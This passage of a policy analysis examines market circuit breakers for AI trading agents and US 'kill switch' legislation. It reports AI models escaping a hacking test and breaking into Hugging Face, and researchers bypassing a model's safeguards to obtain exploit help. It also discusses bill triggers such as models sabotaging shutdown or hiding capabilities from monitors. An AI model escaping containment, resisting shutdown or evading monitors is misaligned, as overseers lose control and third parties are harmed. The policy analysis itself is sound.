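A circuit breaker at one exchange can make matters worse at another. Suppose a large exchange has buyers for 9,000 shares a minute and a small one has buyers for 3,000. The 400 agents together sell 30,000 a minute. If they divide their orders in proportion, each exchange receives two and a half times as many shares as its buyers want. If the large exchange blocks the agents and they all move to the small one, the small exchange receives ten times as many shares as its buyers want.

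The falling price would attract some buyers to the small exchange, which would soften the crash there. But traders who use both exchanges would also push the price down on the large one. No study seems to have measured how much trading would move if only one venue stopped AI agents.

In the US, the Limit Up-Limit Down rule pauses trading in a share at every venue, which largely prevents traders from getting around a pause by moving to another exchange. Cryptocurrency exchanges have no equivalent worldwide rule, and neither do the marketplaces where agents might buy computing power or one another's services. Tomašev and colleagues call for international standards so that no country becomes a haven for harmful agents.

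Reid and colleagues found that companies have no forum for planning a joint halt and no legal protection for carrying one out. An operator that stopped a whole market might have to compensate customers for trades they missed. Competing marketplaces that agreed to close together might also face questions under competition law. Reid and colleagues argue that shared mechanisms for halting markets will be cheaper to build now than after large numbers of agents depend on the existing systems.

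A central authority could stop agents everywhere, but it would also be a tempting target. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might take over the controls and disable them or turn them against others. An attacker could do serious damage just by halting every agent. One safeguard would be to let several independent bodies trigger a short pause but require a majority of them to extend it.

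### Restarting

In the design proposed by Tomašev and colleagues, a halt sends the problem to analysts, and full activity resumes after they classify it and, if necessary, contain it. This gives them time to find a fault but does not limit how long the market stays closed. Regulators' staff took almost five months to publish their full account of the Flash Crash. A workable rule would need a default, such as letting trading resume after ten minutes unless someone gives a reason to extend the halt.

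A halt may also leave agents' jobs half finished. Suppose an agent is selling one share to buy another and has given the purchase to a second agent. If a halt stops the sale but not the purchase, the owner ends up with both shares and perhaps too little cash. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want operators to track every task an agent has passed on, so that they can stop and restart the tasks together. This is manageable within one company but much harder when the second agent belongs to someone else.

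The venue then has to deal with the orders that built up. If 240 agents still have 300 shares each to sell, readmitting 40 agents a minute would limit sales to the 12,000 shares a minute that buyers can take, and all the agents would be back within six minutes. The venue should readmit agents in random sequence, since those that return later may get worse prices. An auction would avoid this unfairness by giving every agent the same price, if enough buyers took part.

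Cancelling the old orders may not help while the headline is uncorrected, because the same models will probably make the same decision again. A restart rule could require brokers to give their agents any correction from the company or the exchange before the agents may trade again.

Reid and colleagues also propose a clearance period, during which owners can cancel a transaction before it becomes final. This suits an order for office supplies that the seller has not yet shipped. It works less well for shares, because the buyer may have resold them within seconds, and cancelling the first trade would leave the buyer owing shares to someone else. Buyers who feared such cancellations might also stay away during a crash, when they are most needed.

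## Government orders to slow or shut down AI systems

A government can stop many AI agents at once by ordering the company that runs their model to withdraw it. The US government used an export law to force such a withdrawal in June 2026. Members of Congress have since proposed laws written specifically for such orders.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to find security weaknesses in software and show how to exploit them, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*.

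The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. The models were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare article.

Anyone whose trading agent ran on Fable 5 had to switch to another model or trade by hand. The controls named only two models, so customers could presumably use Anthropic's older ones. An order covering all of a company's models would be far more disruptive, especially since nine of the ten broker platforms in Chmiel's survey supported Claude.

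The narrowly written order had a broad effect because Anthropic could not tell which users it covered. An order to stop only trading agents could affect other users too if the company could not tell which requests came from those agents.

### Which companies and models the House bill covers

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917 (U.S. Congress, 2026), in the House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would give new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

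The bill covers a company that meets three conditions:

- It runs an AI system, or a product containing one, whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices.
- It offers the system to others, for example through an online service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

CISA would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that. The bill exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

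The largest AI companies would clearly qualify. Retail brokers probably would not, even though their customers use agents to place trades. Robinhood's agent accounts held a total of about $250 million this autumn, so Robinhood cannot be earning $500 million a year from them. Some of the models that agents use might also fall outside the bill. Wang and Saxena crashed their simulated market with small, cheap models, and the computing power used to build such a model may have cost less than $100 million.

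### What a company would have to be able to do

A covered company would need the technical ability to stop running the model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down completely. It would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it.

The power to suspend a pattern of use suits a market crash best. A provider might stop its model from producing share orders while people keep using it to write letters or check prescriptions. The provider would first have to distinguish those orders from its other traffic.

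Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes the bill as also requiring companies to be able to throttle a model. But the bill's text only requires CISA to consider mandating throttling, among other graduated measures, when it writes its rules, so CISA could leave it out. That would be worse for markets, where throttling seems a better first response than a full shutdown.

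### When the government could give an order

The Secretary could give an order after any of four kinds of incident:

1. The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
3. The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
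4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that an incident "has occurred". Incidents during structured testing do not count. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must carry it out, preserve the model and its records, and warn users as far as practicable. CISA checks that the company has complied, and the Secretary reports to Congress.

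Only the second kind of incident requires harm, so the government could act before a model that resists shutdown injures anyone, but it could not act on a forecast. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a model "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the bill uses the words "credible risk" only in the graduated measures that CISA must consider.

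Lieu's office says the bill addresses two recent incidents, but neither fits it well. In the Anthropic withdrawal, researchers had bypassed a safeguard, but nobody reported that the model had caused damage or pursued a goal of its own, so the Secretary would probably have had no grounds for an order.

The other incident began in July, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This looks much more like a loss of control. However, the bill is written for technology that a company makes available to others, and OpenAI had not yet released one of the models. OpenAI could also argue that the incident was part of a test, though a model that has escaped onto the internet is hardly in the "controlled environment" that the bill's definition of testing requires.

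### A four-minute crash under the bill

Suppose a fake headline leads the 400 agents from the earlier examples to sell their $12 million of shares within four minutes. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the agents' owners ended up 5.2% worse off than if they had done nothing. A loss of 5.2% on $12 million is $624,000, less than a hundredth of the $100 million the bill requires.

A larger crash might reach the threshold, depending on what counts as damage. If a company worth $2 billion loses 5% of its market value, its shareholders lose $100 million on paper, but those who do not sell lose nothing if the price recovers ten minutes later. The bill does not define economic damage, so the Secretary would have to decide during the crash whether paper losses count.

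The damage must also come from conduct that the developer or operator did not intend. An agent that sells on news of an accounting investigation is doing roughly what its owner wanted, even if nobody wanted 400 agents to do it together. The case for an order is stronger if the headline is false, since no owner intends to sell on a hoax. But the bill refers to the conduct of one technology. If agents running on three companies' models cause $50 million of damage per model, the total is $150 million, but perhaps no single model has passed the threshold.

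The loss-of-control definition, by contrast, sets no minimum amount of damage. It includes an AI system that goes against its operator's instructions in critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context", and the US government counts financial services as critical infrastructure. A single agent that ignored its customer's instructions and sold some shares might therefore qualify. The bill fits that kind of case better than disruption caused by thousands of agents following their instructions.

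Even if a crash qualified, an order could not arrive within four minutes. Somebody would have to notice the fall, trace it to a particular model, estimate the damage and consult two senior officials before the Secretary could sign it. The US trading halts of March 2020 began automatically when an index crossed a threshold, and even they took about a minute to reach the futures market. Crossing the bill's damage threshold would not stop anything automatically.

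Knight Capital's failure in 2012 lasted about 45 minutes and lost the firm an average of about $10 million a minute. Losses from a similar failure by a covered AI model would pass $100 million after ten minutes. A very well prepared government might just manage to issue an order in the remaining 35 minutes, but a broker or an exchange could act sooner.

An order makes more sense when the damage builds over days. Suppose an update to a popular model makes shopping agents overpay by $20 million a day. An order on the sixth day would come after $100 million in overpayments but would prevent further losses. The government could also order the agents involved in a crash to stay out of the market until the model's developer finds the cause.

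### How quickly a company can stop its own model

OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The statement was about how OpenAI controls its most advanced models, and it may not apply to the millions of requests that customers' agents send.

If it did apply, most of the delay would come from the time people took to decide. The 400 agents together sell 500 shares a second. If someone gave the halt order as soon as the headline appeared, the agents would sell 17,500 of their 120,000 shares before the model stopped. If the decision took three minutes, they would sell 107,500. Cutting the shutdown time from 35 seconds to five would prevent the sale of 15,000 shares in either case. An automatic trigger could prevent the sale of 90,000 by removing the three-minute decision.

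A model provider could set such a trigger itself, for example by slowing orders when unusually many agents try to sell the same company's shares. The bill would not require this, and the trigger would not affect orders that brokers already held, including stop-loss orders.

### Narrow and broad orders

An order to slow or shut down an AI system does not have to go to the company that made the model. In November 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *AI Kill Switches*, a guide by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji. It describes several levels at which someone could interrupt an AI system, from chips and buildings to networks and software. Each level has an owner who has technical control over it and may have had no part in developing the model. Interventions at each level can be narrow or broad.

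The network and hardware examples in the table come from CSET, and the first row uses the powers in the House bill. The last column applies them to the 400 sellers.

| Level | Narrow order | Broad order | Effect on the 400 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Suspend some accounts or one pattern of use | Cut off every user | The narrow order works if the provider can recognise the sellers; the broad one also stops buyers and unrelated customers |
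| Network | Block one internet address | Cut connections between many addresses | One address may belong to a single customer, or to a broker with thousands |
| Hardware | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole data centre | The provider would probably move the agents' requests to another chip, or even another data centre |

CSET recommends matching the intervention to the incident. Blocking an address or an account may be enough against a criminal who uses a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer noticing may require several broad measures at once, which need more coordination and cause more disruption.

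Whoever issues an order has to know where the incident comes from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls it and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. In the case of the 400 agents, the sales come from many accounts and perhaps several models, but they all pass through brokers to an exchange. The least disruptive order would therefore go to the brokers or the exchange, but the House bill would probably not let the Secretary issue it.

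Cutting off the electricity is the bluntest option, and officials cannot count on it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough today. If the company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. They might not know where the AI agent was running, and data centres have their own backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid.

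Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. That criticism is only partly fair to the House bill, which would require companies to maintain a working switch and CISA to verify that they obeyed an order. But the bill has no quick remedy if a company can't or won't comply.

### Penalties and appeals

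A company that broke the bill's general rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day. The maximum for disobeying an emergency order would be $20 million a day, which is 4% of the annual revenue that the smallest company covered earns from its model. The Secretary could impose a penalty only after notice and a hearing, but could ask the Attorney General to go to court even before a violation. Both routes are slow compared with a crash, though the threat of a large penalty might make companies prepare better.

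A company that thinks an order is wrong has 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued it, to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The order stays in force meanwhile, so a company can't keep a dangerous model running simply by objecting. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

The bill sets no expiry date for orders and offers no compensation for mistaken ones. By contrast, European authorities can suspend a failing bank's payments only until the end of the next business day. An expiry date would suit AI systems too, because it would force the government to justify a longer shutdown. The bill also has no rules for restarting the agents, so they could all return at once.

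### Other proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act, which appears to be Senate bill 5417. It would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the US. The company would decide when to use the switch, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). This avoids most of the delay in the House bill and any risk that the government will abuse the switch. But a company loses money and customers by stopping its own model, so it has a reason to wait. It also may not know that it needs to act. Lieu's office claims in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) that the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face roamed the internet unchecked for four days.

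On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked the request, as Touchberry (2026) reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. The bill could still go through the normal process.

Representative Tom Kean Jr., a Republican from New Jersey, introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) also describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which members of both parties introduced on 15 September. That act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents. One of its backers, Josh Gottheimer, complained that nobody can see the agents in US networks or verify who built them. Standards for identifying agents would help with any pause or throttle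 that depends on distinguishing agents from people.

| Proposal | Who would use the switch | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | The company, or the government by order | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | The company | Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate on 16 September |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kean) | Probably the company, if it matches Kennedy's bill | Introduced in the House on 24 September |
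| California executive order | Still to be worked out | Governor Gavin Newsom's office announced it on 18 September |
| UK amendment on data centres | Would reach data centres in the UK | The government rejected calls for a kill switch in September |

California's order is the only one of these measures that has taken effect. Its stated aim is to speed up independent oversight and "advance the creation" of a kill switch, so it does not provide one. Congress might also limit what California can do. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

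*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes the argument that a British kill switch would do nothing about superintelligent systems built in the US. The same weakness applies to ordinary trading agents. If a customer in London uses an agent whose model runs on American servers, shutting down a British data centre would not stop it.

None of the US bills seems close to passing. Senators from both parties expected no progress in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). One of them, the Democrat Mark Warner, said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the November elections was almost gone. On 12 November, CSET was still describing the bills as proposals.

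### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Many services now depend on AI models, and a shutdown could harm the people who use them. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Bambauer and Nguyen go further, dismissing a switch for rogue AI as science fiction that makes bad policy (*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, Washington Examiner, 2026). McEachran advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. This is sensible even if none of the bills passes, because Anthropic's customers lost two models under existing law.

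Lieu and Moran propose that the government's response match the severity of the incident. Under their bill, CISA must consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether services could move to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version of a prescription checker would be a good substitute, but reverting might be useless in a market crash, because an older model may react to the same headline in the same way. CISA must weigh these matters only when it writes its general rules, while an emergency order need only be proportionate.

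Supporters also deny that a switch would hold the industry back. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that companies that can stop their agents will be able to use them in riskier markets and win more customers. This is plausible if the company controls the switch, but government control might make customers wary of relying on a single American model.

A government could also misuse the power, for example to punish a company it dislikes. The loss-of-control definition makes this easier because AI models often do things their developers did not intend, and almost any use in finance or medicine could count as high-stakes. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who may use a kill switch, what it shuts off and when its use is justified.

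Lieu replies that the government needs a "clear authority and process". His office calls the use of export law against Anthropic awkward. The House bill would at least add a list of incidents, a report to Congress and a right of appeal, but it would not stop the government from using export law again. Kennedy's simpler answer to the fear of misuse is to leave the switch with the company. Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected this as another delay.

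The sponsors of the House bill also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut models down. Voters who support that requirement may still disagree about who should control the shutdown.

These orders are largely ineffective against open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. A developer that receives an order can shut down its own service but not copies that others run. This matters for markets because DeepSeek has usually published its weights, and its model deepened price falls the most in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

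Lieu's case for acting anyway is that advanced closed-weight models are already carrying out unauthorised hacks of other companies, as his office quotes him in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The bill also requires CISA to consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definitions. Neither gives the government a way to stop a copy running on somebody's own computer. But if that copy trades shares, its orders have to go through a broker, which can refuse them whichever model produced them.
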